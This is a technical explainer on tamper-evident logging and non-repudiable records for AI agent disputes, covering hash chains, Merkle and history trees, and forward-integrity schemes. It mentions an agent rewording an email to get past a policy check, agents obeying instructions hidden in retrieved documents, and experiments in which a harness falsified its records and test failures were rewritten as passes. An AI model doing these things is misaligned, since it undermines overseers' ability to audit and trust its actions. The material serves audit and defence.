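# Tamper-evident logs and non-repudiable records of what AI agents do

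## The disputes that agent records are meant to settle

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that acts for someone else by calling tools and sending messages. It may place orders, pay invoices or hand part of a job to another agent, and the software that runs it normally writes a log, a running list of what happened and when. A log is tamper-evident if a checker can detect any later change to it. A record is non-repudiable if a party cannot convincingly deny having sent, received or done what it describes. Both ideas come from computer security and are older than language models. In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey designed a log for computers that an attacker might capture. Their paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, lists mobile software agents running on a hostile party's machine among the log's possible users.

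Suppose an employee lets a planning agent run by their firm spend up to 10,000 euros on parts. The planning agent delegates the purchase to an ordering agent run by an outside purchasing service, and the ordering agent deals with the supplier's agent. The firm needed 50 units at 40 euros each, or 2,000 euros in total. The ordering agent bought 500 units for 20,000 euros, twice the employee's limit. The supplier has shipped the goods and wants to be paid.

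The firm says it asked for 50 units and that nobody had authority to spend more than 10,000 euros. The purchasing service says its agent passed on the number it received. The supplier points to a well-formed order for 500 units from an agent that, as far as the supplier could tell, had the right to place it. Any of them could be correct. The planning agent may have added the extra zero when it wrote its instruction, the ordering agent when it read the instruction, or the supplier's agent when it recorded the order. Somebody may also have edited a file since. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a design for auditing groups of agents and robots, starts from the same problem after an industrial accident, where the vendor, algorithm provider, factory operator, insurer and regulator all have reason to blame one another.

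### What is in dispute

The dispute raises several questions that need different evidence. The simplest is what the agents did. Did the ordering agent send an order for 500 units at 40 euros, and did the supplier's agent accept it? Copies of the messages would answer that if everyone trusted the copies.

Parties may also dispute the sequence of events. If the planning agent sent a correction ("50, not 500"), it matters whether the correction arrived before or after the order went out. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends an email after reading customer records. The log shows the reading and the sending, but omits that a policy check blocked an earlier version, that the agent reworded it, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without those steps, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from a retry that got around the policy.

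Which agent acted is a separate question, because outsiders see only the last agent in a chain. The supplier's log will name the ordering agent but may not include the planning agent behind it. Nian and colleagues describe a record that shows one agent's call to an outside service but not the agent that had set the task.

As for authority, the employee gave the 10,000-euro limit to the planning agent, but the order doesn't show whether that agent passed it on. Even a recorded "yes" may not prove that an action was authorised. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm's policy requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment, through a grant from a central authorisation server. For one email, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation under a user's name, but the server's log, which was complete for the period,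 contained no grant. The email therefore broke the policy, even though somebody had apparently clicked "confirm".

Who is liable for the 20,000 euros is a separate question from who did what. Nian and colleagues include "who was responsible" in the verdict that an audit should deliver, but they measure whether an auditor can recover the chain from user to agent to tool to service, which shows who did what for whom. Zhao and colleagues hold that even a complete set of records cannot establish legal responsibility or what the approving person understood or intended. That seems right for the running example, where a perfect record could show that the ordering agent changed 50 to 500 without settling whether the purchasing service, the firm or the supplier should bear the loss.

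### Why an ordinary log settles none of this

An ordinary log is a text file or a database table, and whoever administers the machine can change 500 to 50 without leaving any visible sign of the edit. In the example, three companies each keep such a log, and each stands to gain or lose from what its log contains. If the logs disagree, an arbitrator has no way to tell which is most reliable. Even a company with an accurate log cannot show that it is accurate.

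The tools that developers use to follow an agent's steps were not designed to settle disputes. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, note that such tools are designed on the assumption that a single party writes and reads the log and only wants to find the bug. Du and Chen point out that debugging logs do not establish who wrote an entry, in what order the entries came, or whether any are missing.

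In *Hearsay* (2026), Dai, Yang and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks in use for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness, the code that calls tools on the model's behalf and writes down what happened. They found none. Thirteen frameworks kept no such record, and the other three kept only an append-only log that the same software wrote. A language model made these judgments, citing file and line as evidence, and a second model from another vendor also found no framework that qualified. The study's human check did not cover this property. Dai and colleagues call a record backed only by the harness "hearsay", after the courtroom rule that a party's account of its own conduct does not prove it. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)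 also says that agent systems lack non-repudiation and audit trail integrity.

### Hashes, keys and signatures

The remedies rest on a few cryptographic tools. A hash function turns data of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. SHA-256, the function that Bindschaedler and colleagues use, produces a 32-byte hash. The same input always gives the same hash. Changing "500 units" to "50 units" produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. So if the supplier noted the hash of an order on Monday, and the firm produces a document with that hash on Friday, it is the same order. But anyone can compute a hash, so an operator can edit an entry and store a new hash beside it. The edit can then be detected only if someone else kept the old hash.

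A message authentication code adds a secret key that the sender and receiver share. The sender computes a short code from the message and the key, and the receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. If they match, the receiver knows that the message arrived unaltered and came from someone who holds the key. An arbitrator can conclude much less, because if the supplier produces an order for 500 units with a valid code, the purchasing service can reply that the supplier also had the key and could have made the code itself. This is why, as IEEE's *Non-repudiation* explains, shared-key techniques cannot support non-repudiation on their own.

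Digital signatures remove the need for a shared secret. The signer makes a signature with a private key, which it keeps to itself. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't make one. In practice, the signer usually hashes the message first and signs the hash. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the recipient can use the signature as evidence to a third party that the claimed signer made it. The standard calls this non-repudiation, though the word's legal meaning is a separate question. If the ordering agent signed its order, the supplier can take the order to any arbitrator, who can check it without having to trust the supplier.

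A signature only links a message to a key. Linking that key to a company or person requires a certificate from someone who vouches for the key's owner, and the arrangement fails if the private key leaks. An agent's key typically sits on a server, so a valid signature on "500 units" shows only that someone or something with access to the key signed it. That could be the agent, an engineer at the purchasing service or a thief.

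A signature also does not protect a log from its own signer. If the purchasing service holds the key that signs its log, it can rewrite the log and sign the new version, and both versions will pass the signature check. Designers therefore link the entries in a hash chain, so that changing one entry breaks the links after it. They also give the latest hash to an outside party.

### Unchanged, complete and true

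Tamper-evident logging does not stop anyone from destroying a log. It lets a checker tell afterwards that someone has altered a record, whereas a tamper-proof record would be one that nobody can alter. Schneier and Kelsey wrote that no cryptographic method can prevent the deletion of entries, and that anyone who needs to prevent it must use hardware that writes only once, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. Zhao and colleagues criticize six common claims about agents, including "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." The evidence they propose cannot establish that logs are tamper-proof.

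Detecting tampering also requires somebody to audit the log. Crosby and Wallach include this requirement in their definition of tamper evidence in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, the 2009 paper behind many later designs. If the keeper of a log knows that nobody will audit an entry, it can falsify the entry undetected, and the log is then not tamper-evident, whatever cryptography it contains.

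Calling a log "complete" causes more trouble than calling it "tamper-proof". Suppose the purchasing service's log passes every check against a hash that an outsider kept. The firm then knows that the log has integrity, meaning that the entries up to that hash are the ones the service committed to. The firm still doesn't know whether the log contains everything it should, which is called log completeness. The planning agent's correction to 50 may have arrived in time and never reached the log. The firm also doesn't know whether the entries are true, since the service's software may have written "instruction received: 500 units" when the message read 50.

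Dai and colleagues tested how much integrity checks help an auditor. They had a coding agent's harness hash-chain its own record, then made it falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, but a separate record that the researchers kept outside the harness exposed every falsification. Records can also have gaps when nobody falsifies them. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, the widely used harness SWE-agent refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. For this or one similar reason, calls were missing from the records of 19 of its 28 runs with one vendor's model, and each of those records looked orderly and complete.

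Zhao and colleagues prove that a log alone cannot establish that every order an agent placed was authorized, however well the log is protected against tampering. In one possible history, an ordering agent places two authorized orders. In another, it also places a third without authority, and its operator keeps that order out of the log. Both histories produce the same log, including the signatures. Any rule that judges from this log alone must give the same verdict on both, so if it finds that every order was authorized, it is wrong about the second. The only safe verdict is "undecidable". Depositing hashes of the log with an outsider doesn't help, because the missing order never entered the log. It is easier to disprove the claim that every order was authorized, which takes only one authenticated order and a complete list of permissions that contains none for it. Financial auditors have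 long made the same distinction, testing separately whether the events in the books occurred and whether the books contain every event.

A log can be false even when the recorder, the component that writes it, copies exactly what it receives. In another of the *Hearsay* experiments, a small program changed the output of a failing software test to a pass before either the model or the log received it. A separate log of the exit code, the number a program returns when it ends, exposed the change because it still showed the failure in all 11 runs where the test had failed.

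### Who might falsify the record

How much protection a design gives depends on whom its designers expected to cheat, and the literature works with three quite different suspects.

Schneier and Kelsey assume that the machine keeping the log works correctly until an attacker takes it over. They aim to stop the attacker from reading earlier entries or changing them undetected. (Later writers call the second protection forward integrity.) Entries made after the takeover are unprotected, because the attacker then controls what the machine writes. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the same limit for agents, and consider an intruder who may try to edit, delete or reorder the older entries, or show different histories to different people. For the 20,000-euro order, the entry for 500 units can still count as evidence if someone broke into the purchasing service's server the night after the order,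 but if the break-in happened the night before, the intruder may have written it.

Crosby and Wallach drop the assumption of an honest period. In their model, the log's operator, who alone writes and signs the log, may have been dishonest from the first entry. The purchasing service could rewrite the record on the day the complaint arrives, or keep one version for the firm and another for the supplier, which is known as a split view. Protection therefore depends on people other than the operator. Each party that submits an entry gets back a commitment, a short signed value that fixes the whole log up to that point, and immediately passes it on to auditors, who demand proof that later commitments extend the earlier ones. At least one auditor must be incorruptible. Crosby and Wallach think this model describes the real threat better than the intruder model does, and that seems right for a commercial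 dispute, where the holder of the log is one of the parties.

The remaining suspect is an insider who leaves the log intact but puts false statements in it. Du and Chen consider an insider who signs malicious content with a valid key, and they do not count this as an attack on the record. The message passes every check and the record attributes it to the insider, which is the outcome they want. If the ordering agent signs a false statement that the planning agent asked for 500 units, no hash or signature will show that it is false. The record still helps the firm, because the purchasing service cannot later replace the statement with a more convenient one, and the firm can compare it with the planning agent's own signed instruction. Agents can also sign false or malicious content without any insider intending it. A language model may misread a quantity, or obey an instruction that a stranger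 has hidden in a document it retrieved, and the agent then signs the result with the same valid key.

All of this depends on signing keys not being stolen. Du and Chen explicitly assume that they aren't, so that "certified authorship equals conduct", and leave key management to existing practice. If a thief had the ordering agent's key, the record would attribute the order for 500 units to the purchasing service, and every signature in it would be valid.

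## Hash chains and Merkle trees

The hash chain grew out of the problem of dating documents. An inventor who wants to prove when an idea was first written down can use a bound notebook with numbered pages, where a late insertion would leave marks. Digital files can be altered without leaving such marks. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) develops a digital replacement for the notebook, starting from the obvious solution, a service that stores a dated copy of every document. That service could read every document and would need a lot of storage. Clients can avoid both problems by sending only the document's hash, but a dishonest service could still collude with a client and sign a false date.

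Their remedy was to link the certificates. Each one holds the document's hash, the client's identity, the time and a sequence number, along with the same details from the previous certificate and a hash that depends on the earlier ones. The service also tells each client who made the next request. Anyone who doubts a document's date can check that the next client's certificate contains the document's hash, and can keep checking along the chain in either direction. The service can't post-date a document, because the certificate would have to include details of requests that nobody has made yet. It can't back-date one either, because other clients already hold the certificates from that time. It could still fake an entire chain that is longer than any challenger would be willing to check.

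A timestamp shows that a document existed by a certain time, though the document may be much older. Haber and Stornetta point out that the timestamp also rules out an earlier date if stamping is part of the event itself, as when a telephone switch has to link each call to the previous one before it can process the call. An agent's recorder could likewise link each message the agent sends to the previous one before the message goes out. Incoming messages are harder to date this way because the recorder could hold back the planning agent's correction for an hour before stamping it.

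### A chain over one agent's log

Suppose that the ordering agent made the mistake, and that its recorder wrote these eight entries, numbered from zero:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| X0 | Instruction from the planning agent: buy 50 units |
| X1 | Price request to the supplier's agent |
| X2 | Quote from the supplier's agent: 40 euros a unit |
| X3 | Order to the supplier's agent: 500 units |
| X4 | Acceptance from the supplier's agent |
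| X5 | Correction from the planning agent: "50, not 500" |
| X6 | Shipping notice |
| X7 | Invoice for 20,000 euros |

After each entry, the recorder computes a running hash:

C_i = H(C_{i-1} || X_i)

H is the hash function, the two bars mean joining two pieces of data end to end, and the value before C0 is a fixed blank. C_i therefore depends on every entry up to X_i. Once the purchasing service signs C_i, the signed value is a commitment to the log up to that entry.

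If the service later changes X0 to read "500 units", C0 changes, and so do C1 to C7. If it removes X5, the values up to C4 stay the same, but the next one becomes H(C4 || X6), which the recorder never computed. If it swaps X5 and X6, so that the correction seems to arrive too late to stop the shipment, every value from C5 onward changes. An auditor who recomputes the chain finds the first mismatch at the point where the service altered the log.

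The service can still edit an entry, recompute every hash from that entry onward, and sign the new hashes. Only someone who kept a commitment from the original chain, made at that entry or a later one, can then detect the edit.

Deleting entries from the end is even easier. The service deletes X5, X6 and X7 and claims that its recorder stopped after the acceptance. The remaining links all check out because no later entry is left whose link would fail, and C4 is a genuine commitment with a valid signature. The firm can expose the deletion only if it holds C5 or a later commitment, or has other evidence that the log was once longer.

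### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

Suppose the firm holds C7 and wants to check that the order, X3, is in the log that C7 commits to. With a chain, the service must send data for every entry from X3 to the end. This is manageable for eight entries, but for a log of 80 million, Crosby and Wallach calculate that the proof for a randomly chosen entry would average 40 million hashes, or about 800 MB.

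A Merkle tree gives a much shorter proof. Ralph Merkle had used such trees in 1980 to authenticate a directory of public keys, and Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, put them in place of the chain of timestamps. The recorder hashes each entry, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root:

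```
                     root
                /            \
          h0123                h4567
         /     \              /     \
      h01       h23        h45       h67
      / \       / \        / \       / \
    h0   h1   h2   h3    h4   h5   h6   h7
```

Here h3 is the hash of X3, and h23 is the hash of h2 and h3 joined together. The root depends on all eight entries, so the service can sign it as a commitment. To prove that X3 is in the log, the service sends the firm X3 itself and three hashes: h2, h01 and h4567. The firm, which already has the root, does the rest:

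1. It hashes X3 to get h3.
2. It joins h2 and h3 and hashes them to get h23.
3. It joins h01 and h23 and hashes them to get h0123.
4. It joins h0123 and h4567, hashes them, and compares the result with the root.

If they match, the order is in the log, because the service could only pass off a different order as X3 by finding two inputs with the same hash. With SHA-256, the three hashes take 96 bytes. Each doubling of the log adds one hash, so a log of 80 million entries needs 27. Bayer and colleagues proposed printing each day's root in a newspaper, which libraries would keep on microfilm. Anyone who had saved their document and its list of hashes could then prove the document's date without the service's help.

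### Consistency proofs and the history tree

Every new entry changes the root. Roots from different days look unrelated, so an auditor who holds two of them can't tell from the roots alone whether the later log contains the earlier one. Crosby and Wallach's history tree solves this problem.

Version n of the tree holds the entries X0 to Xn and has its own root, C_n, with a blank marker wherever the tree has no entries yet. (From here on, C_n means this root, not a value in a chain.) Once a subtree is full, its hash can never change, and Crosby and Wallach call its top node frozen. In the log above, h01 freezes when X1 arrives, and h23 and h0123 freeze when X3 arrives. Anyone who has the right frozen hashes can therefore recompute an old root by replacing everything that came later with blanks.

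Say the firm received C2 when the quote came in and C6 after the shipping notice, when the log had seven entries. The firm asks for a proof that the log behind C6 extends the log behind C2. The service sends five hashes: h01, h2, h3, h45 and h6. The firm first rebuilds version 2:

1. It hashes h2 with a blank, because X3 did not exist yet.
2. It hashes h01 with that result, which gives the left half of the tree as it stood at version 2.
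3. It hashes the left half with a blank for the empty right half, and compares the result with C2.

It then uses the same five hashes to rebuild version 6:

1. It hashes h2 with h3 to get h23, and h01 with h23 to get h0123, the finished left half.
2. It hashes h6 with a blank, and then h45 with that result, to get the right half.
3. It hashes the two halves together and compares the result with C6.

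If both comparisons succeed, h01 and h2 went into both roots, so X0, X1 and X2 are the same in both versions. The firm knows this without seeing them. If the service had changed X0 from 50 units to 500 after issuing C2, version 6 would contain a different h01, and no single value of h01 would make both comparisons succeed.

Crosby and Wallach formalize this as historical consistency. Take two commitments C_j and C_k, with j no greater than k, and a valid consistency proof between them. If valid inclusion proofs show that entry i is X′_i under C_j and X″_i under C_k, where i is no greater than j, then X′_i must equal X″_i. An operator can still keep two conflicting histories, but can't produce a consistency proof that joins them. In *SoK*, a 2023 survey of these schemes, Meyer objects to the common name "append-only log" because operators can fork such logs, and outsiders can detect a fork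 only afterwards, by comparing the commitments they hold.

Later designs simplified the tree a little. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), the specification for public logs of website certificates, defines a tree that differs mainly in how it treats an incomplete right-hand side. Its proof for the same step, from three entries to seven, needs four hashes instead of five. Meyer judges the history tree strictly more complex and less efficient than this version. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a July 2026 draft standard, uses the simpler tree to build such logging into the certificates themselves.

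### What the proofs cost

Another way to shorten proofs is to add shortcuts to the chain. Maniatis and Baker's *Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists* describes a log in which every entry links to the one before it, every second entry also links two places back, every fourth entry four places back, and so on. A proof can then cross a long log in a few hops. But several routes now connect the same two entries, and a dishonest operator could make the routes disagree. To catch this, Maniatis and Baker have each verifier keep a short list of earlier hashes. Crosby and Wallach argue that an auditor new to the log must still read all of it before relying on the shortcuts.

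In their comparison of the three designs below, n is the number of entries in the log. O(n) means growth in proportion to n, and O(log n) means growth by a fixed amount each time n doubles.

| | Hash chain | Skip list | History tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to add an entry | O(1) | O(1) | O(log n) |
| Consistency proof from version k | O(n − k) | O(n) | O(log n) |
| Inclusion proof for entry k | O(n − k) | O(n) | O(log n) |
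| Hashes that a returning auditor stores | none | O(log n) | O(log n) |
| Consistency proof for a returning auditor, last there at entry j | no saving | O(n − j) | O(log(n − j)) |
| Inclusion proof of entry i for a returning auditor | no saving | O(log(n − i)) | O(log(n − i)) |

The chain and the skip list win only on adding entries.

Crosby and Wallach built a prototype and tested it on four million log entries from their department's servers, which they replayed twenty times to reach 80 million. An inclusion proof for a random entry was about 3 KB, compared with 800 MB for the hash chain. On one core of a 2.4 GHz desktop processor, the prototype added 1,750 entries a second. Signing the commitments took 83 percent of that time, and moving the signing elsewhere raised the rate to 10,500. They estimated a rate of 17,000 a second if the logger signed only one commitment in sixteen, which is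 safe because a later commitment also covers the earlier entries.

Disk access slowed the prototype far more than cryptography did. It could produce 8,600 inclusion proofs a second for recent entries still in memory, but only 32 a second for entries scattered across the whole log. The tree added 13.6 GB to the 14.0 GB log, partly because each node carried data for searching. Even on a desktop computer from 2007, the prototype logged 1,750 entries a second, far more than a single purchasing agent would write.

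### Why somebody has to audit

Crosby and Wallach argue that any comparison of these designs should include the work of auditing, because a log that nobody audits is not tamper-evident. Suppose the service issues C5 when the correction arrives, and knows that nobody will ever ask for a consistency proof from C5 to a later commitment. It can go back to C4, leave out the correction, and log the shipping notice as the new X5. All the proofs between the new commitments will be valid. An auditor could detect the fraud only if somebody presented the old C5.

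Every commitment therefore needs some chance of being audited, though the chance can be small. If auditors check a random tenth of the commitments, a service whose tampering affects fifty of them has about a 0.5 percent chance of escaping detection. Random checks save work only with a tree, because the auditor of a chain must go through every entry between two commitments anyway. This work cancels the chain's advantage in adding entries, and each additional auditor has to repeat it.

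Crosby and Wallach imagine the auditors as companies that share a log and each check the commitments that concern them, or as accounting firms that audit their clients' logs. In the running example, the employee's firm has a good reason to audit the entries about its own orders and little reason to look at anyone else's. This partial auditing is enough as long as some honest auditor receives each commitment and the auditors occasionally compare the commitments they hold.

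### Searching a log and deleting from it

A tree can also prove that a list of search results is complete. Crosby and Wallach's Merkle aggregation gives each entry a label and each inner node a summary of the labels below it. A parent's hash covers its children's hashes and labels, so changing a label changes the root.

For example, a log might hold eight orders, worth 800, 2,000, 400, 20,000, 500, 300, 700 and 900 euros, with each node labelled with the largest order beneath it. The firm asks for every order over 10,000 euros. The service returns the 20,000-euro order and three stubs, each with a hash and a label. One stub covers the last four orders and is labelled 900, another covers the first two and is labelled 2,000, and the third covers only the 400-euro order. The firm recomputes the root from these pieces and sees that no order over 10,000 euros can be under any stub.

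The summary must be one where, if a node's label matches the search, the label of every node above it matches too. The maximum has this property, but the average doesn't. The first four orders average 5,800 euros, so a search for orders over 10,000 euros would skip the half of the tree that contains one.

The same labels allow what Crosby and Wallach call safe deletion. Suppose the parties agree that the service may delete any order of 1,000 euros or less. The service replaces the last four orders with one stub labeled 900, and the 800-euro and 400-euro orders with a stub each. If an auditor later asks for a deleted order, the service shows the path from the root to the stub, whose label proves that the rule allowed the deletion. If the service had deleted the 20,000-euro order, the stub would need either the label 20,000, which breaks the rule, or a false label that wouldn't match the commitments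 already issued.

Crosby and Wallach deleted everything except one server's entries from the four-million-entry log, which removed 98 percent of the entries and 95 percent of the tree's nodes. The method has limits. The parties must choose the labels when they start the log, so they can't later prove compliance with a deletion rule that needs a different label. An auditor who holds a commitment from the middle of a deleted stretch can no longer have it checked, so audits must come before deletion. The method also relies on whoever submits an entry to label it correctly. If the 20,000-euro order entered the log with the label 900 and nobody audited it at the time, the service could delete it and still produce a valid proof.

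### Two implementation errors and the ageing of hash functions

Bitcoin uses a Merkle tree to commit to the transactions in each block, and the design of that tree included both of the best-known mistakes in building Merkle trees.

Bitcoin's Merkle tree hashes leaves and inner nodes in the same way. An inner node is the hash of two 32-byte hashes joined together, so a 64-byte entry can pass for an inner node. Suppose an ordering agent's recorder used the same design and logged incoming messages as raw bytes. A supplier could send a 64-byte message whose second half is the hash of an invented order. It could then present an inclusion proof for that order, one step longer than usual, that treats the message as an inner node, and every hash would match. Bitcoin transactions have a fixed format, which makes this attack harder. According to *Weaknesses in Bitcoin’s Merkle Root Construction* (2019),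 fooling a lightweight client, which checks inclusion proofs without downloading whole blocks, would take about 2^81 attempts, when it should take 2^128.

A verifier who knows how many entries the log has can reject a proof of the wrong length. Hashing leaves and inner nodes differently is more robust. Laurie and colleagues add a zero byte to the front of each leaf and a one byte to the front of each inner node before hashing, and the history tree also hashes the two differently.

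The other mistake concerns lists that don't divide evenly into pairs. Bitcoin's algorithm pairs a leftover hash with a copy of itself. *Full Disclosure* (2012) reported to Bitcoin's developers that the lists [a, b, c] and [a, b, c, c] therefore have the same root. If c is an order for 500 units, the same root matches a log with one such order and a log with two. In Bitcoin, an attacker could send a computer a copy of a valid block with its last transactions repeated. The computer would reject the copy, record its identifier as invalid, and then refuse the genuine block because it has the same identifier. The history tree avoids the problem by filling gaps with a blank marker.

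Bitcoin's developers kept the algorithm and added a check for repeated hashes. According to Bitcoin Optech's *Merkle tree vulnerabilities*, a variant of the bug returned in 2016, and developers found and fixed another in 2023. In July 2026, *Btc-verified* (ProofOfKeags, 2026) announced a machine-checked proof that, with this check, two different trees cannot have the same root unless someone finds a SHA-256 collision. The proof covers a model of the algorithm, so the software people run could still differ from it.

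Even a correct tree depends on its hash function, which can become insecure as attacks improve. The prototype history tree used SHA-1, for which cryptographers have since found collisions. When a function is broken, every old commitment that relies on it becomes doubtful. Haber and Stornetta suggested renewing each certificate before that happens by timestamping it again under a stronger function. A year later, Bayer and colleagues corrected the method. The new timestamp has to cover the document and the certificate together, because otherwise someone who can find collisions could attach the certificate to a different document with the same old hash. An operator who wants a log to remain verifiable after its hash function is broken therefore has to rehash the original entries, along with the old commitments, while the old function is still secure.

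## Protecting entries written before a break-in

A commitment held by an outsider protects every entry before it. Newer entries depend on the recorder's own machine, where an intruder will find the key that authenticates them. If that key never changes, someone who breaks into the purchasing service's server the night after the order can rewrite it and authenticate the new version with the genuine key.

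In a 1997 report, Bellare and Yee proposed that the recorder keep changing its key and destroy the old ones. This protects earlier entries, a property called forward integrity, which Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging* credits them with defining first. Bellare and Yee's recorder uses one key for a set period, then logs the number of entries made in that period. Schneier and Kelsey change the key after every entry.

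### A new key for every entry

The recorder starts with a random secret key, K_0, and sends a copy to a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry X_i, it then takes four steps:

1. It extends a hash chain: Y_i = H(Y_{i-1} || X_i).
2. It computes a message authentication code over the result, Z_i = MAC(K_i, Y_i), and stores Y_i and Z_i with the entry.
3. It computes the next key, K_{i+1} = H(K_i).
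4. It erases K_i.

Nobody can run the hash function backwards, so K_i leads to every later key but to no earlier one. The trusted machine still has K_0 and can compute all the keys and check all the codes. (In the full design, the recorder also encrypts each entry under a key derived from K_i, which stops an intruder from reading the older ones.)

Suppose that the order for 500 units is entry 320, and that an intruder takes control just after the recorder finishes entry 500. The server's memory now holds K_501, which lets the intruder write entry 501 and all later entries with valid codes. But changing entry 320 would also change the chain hashes of entries 321 to 500, so the intruder would need new codes for all of these entries, and the recorder has erased the keys needed to make them. Inserting an entry, removing one from the middle or swapping two fails for the same reason. The intruder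 can delete the entire log, but the trusted machine still has K_0, which shows that a log should exist. If the intruder breaks in before the recorder has erased K_500, entry 500 is unprotected too.

A program can try to erase a key and still leave a copy behind. In *Sealing the Window*, Mishra and Sekar had to guard against compilers, which may remove the instruction that overwrites a key because the program never reads that memory again. The operating system may also copy the memory to disk, or leave the old contents behind when it moves them. A backup of the whole server made just after entry 300 would contain K_301, which an attacker could use to forge the order.

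The purchasing service could also keep K_0, so the firm still needs outside parties to hold commitments to guard against the service itself, as with the history tree.

### Where the scheme falls short

As with any shared key, anyone who holds K_0 to check the codes can also forge them, so the codes can't convince an arbitrator. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2012), in *Efficient, Compromise Resilient and Append-Only Cryptographic Schemes for Secure Audit Logging*, give the example of a listed company's books, which present and future shareholders need to verify. The company can't give them all a key that would also let them forge the books.

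Ma and Tsudik identified two further problems. One is the truncation attack, in which an intruder deletes entries from the end of the log. If entries 481 to 500 show the break-in, the intruder can delete them, and the code on entry 480 remains valid. The intruder can't write a new entry 481, because K_481 is gone, so the log has to stop there. But agents don't act at regular intervals, so a log that stops at entry 480 may look as if the agent was simply inactive afterward. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the recorder finishes each log with a closing entry and erases its last key, so nobody can shorten a closed log unnoticed. This doesn't protect a log still in use, which has no closing entry yet.

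The other problem, delayed detection, affects auditors who don't have K_0. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, such an auditor can recompute the hash chain and send only the last hash and its code to the trusted machine for confirmation. The intruder who holds K_501 can change entry 320 to 50 units, recompute the hashes up to entry 500, leave the old codes in place, and write entry 501 with a valid code over the false chain. The auditor finds the chain consistent, and the trusted machine confirms the code on entry 501. The codes on entries 320 to 500 no longer match their hashes, but nobody notices until the trusted machine receives the full log and checks every code. Ma and Tsudik point out that the 1998 paper never mentions such a check and treats the last code as proof of all the others.

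### One tag for the whole log

Ma and Tsudik replace the separate codes with a single running tag:

T_i = H(T_{i-1} || MAC(K_i, X_i))

The recorder overwrites the previous tag and erases the key and the individual code. An intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds only T_500. To cut the log back to entry 480, the intruder would need T_480, which can't be recovered from T_500. The tag also saves space, since the older scheme needs at least 512 bits of hash and code for every entry.

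The recorder keeps two such tags with different starting keys so that auditors can work without the trusted machine. Auditors get one starting key, and only the trusted machine keeps a copy of the other. A dishonest auditor can forge the auditors' tag and deceive the other auditors, but only until the trusted machine checks its own tag.

A second version uses signatures. The private key changes after each entry while the public key stays the same, and the recorder folds each new signature into one aggregate signature for the whole log. Anyone can verify it and only the recorder needs a secret, which answers all three objections. But signing and verifying are slow. On a 1.73 GHz laptop, the three variants that Ma and Tsudik tested took between 5.6 and 30 milliseconds to sign an entry and update the key. Verifying 10,000 entries took 21 seconds with the BM variant, 81 seconds with AR, and five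 and a half minutes with BLS.

Aggregation also prevents the auditor from locating the problem when the check fails, and even checking only the order of entries requires verifying the whole log. Keeping the individual signatures as well would help, but combining signatures takes no secret, so an intruder could combine the first 480 to make a shorter log that passes the check. Ma and Tsudik extended their schemes to prevent this, but according to Yavuz and colleagues, the extension doubles the work of verification.

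Other public-key designs divide the computation differently. Logcrypt, which Holt published in 2006, adapts the 1998 scheme to public keys. BAF, by Yavuz, Ning and Reiter, shifts nearly all the slow arithmetic from the recorder to the verifier. Their later LogFAS lets a verifier check a log of any length with a small, fixed number of slow operations, and check selected entries without checking the rest. The table shows what the designers intended.

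| Design | Who can verify | Detects a shortened log | Auditors detect tampering without the trusted machine | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code for every entry (1998) | Holders of K_0 | No | No | A hash and a code stored for every entry |
| Running tag | Holders of a starting key | Yes | Not if an auditor is dishonest | No check of single entries |
| Logcrypt | Anyone | No | Yes | Authentication data stored for every entry |
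| Aggregate signature | Anyone | Yes | Yes | Slow signing and verification |
| BAF | Anyone | Yes | Yes | Verifiers store keys for every entry of every recorder |
| LogFAS | Anyone | Yes | Yes | The recorder stores key material for every future entry |

In *Attacks on Secure Logging Schemes*, Hartung (2017) broke three of these designs, LogFAS and the BM and AR variants of the aggregate signature. All three had security proofs, and Hartung found the errors in them. Of the variants that Ma and Tsudik timed, that leaves only BLS, the slowest. Its 30 milliseconds per entry is fast enough for an agent that writes a few entries a minute, but too slow for a busy server.

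### The interval before an entry is safe

Forward integrity protects an entry only once the recorder has authenticated it. On Linux, the kernel (the core of the operating system) records each system call, such as a request to open a file or send data, and puts the entry in a queue. A separate program collects and protects it later. In *Logging to the Danger Zone*, Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues (2020) showed that an intruder can take control of the machine and edit the entries about the break-in while they are still in the queue. The queue gets longer under load, as Hoang, Wu and Yuan explain in *Faster Yet Safer*, so an attack that sets off a burst of events leaves more time for tampering.

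Mishra and Sekar compared this interval with the speed of real attacks. They tried working exploits for 15 recent Linux vulnerabilities, and the three fastest took 8, 10 and 15 milliseconds to gain full control and kill the logger. Two widely used loggers, auditd and sysdig, took between one and ten seconds to write an entry to disk under heavy load. A newer logger, eAudit, took about 75 milliseconds under heavy load but close to ten seconds on an idle machine, because idle processor cores held on to their last entries.

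KennyLoggings, which Paccagnella and colleagues built in response, authenticates each entry inside the kernel before it joins the queue. To save time, it computes 200,000 keys in advance, which leaves 3.2 MB of secrets in memory. Hoang and colleagues cut this to 48 bytes in QuickLog2 and reduced the time to authenticate a 256-byte entry from 362 to 205 nanoseconds. QuickLog2 keeps one running tag and updates it with XOR, which combines values bit by bit and gives the same result in any order. An intruder still can't rearrange entries unnoticed, because each entry has its own key and a moved entry no longer matches.

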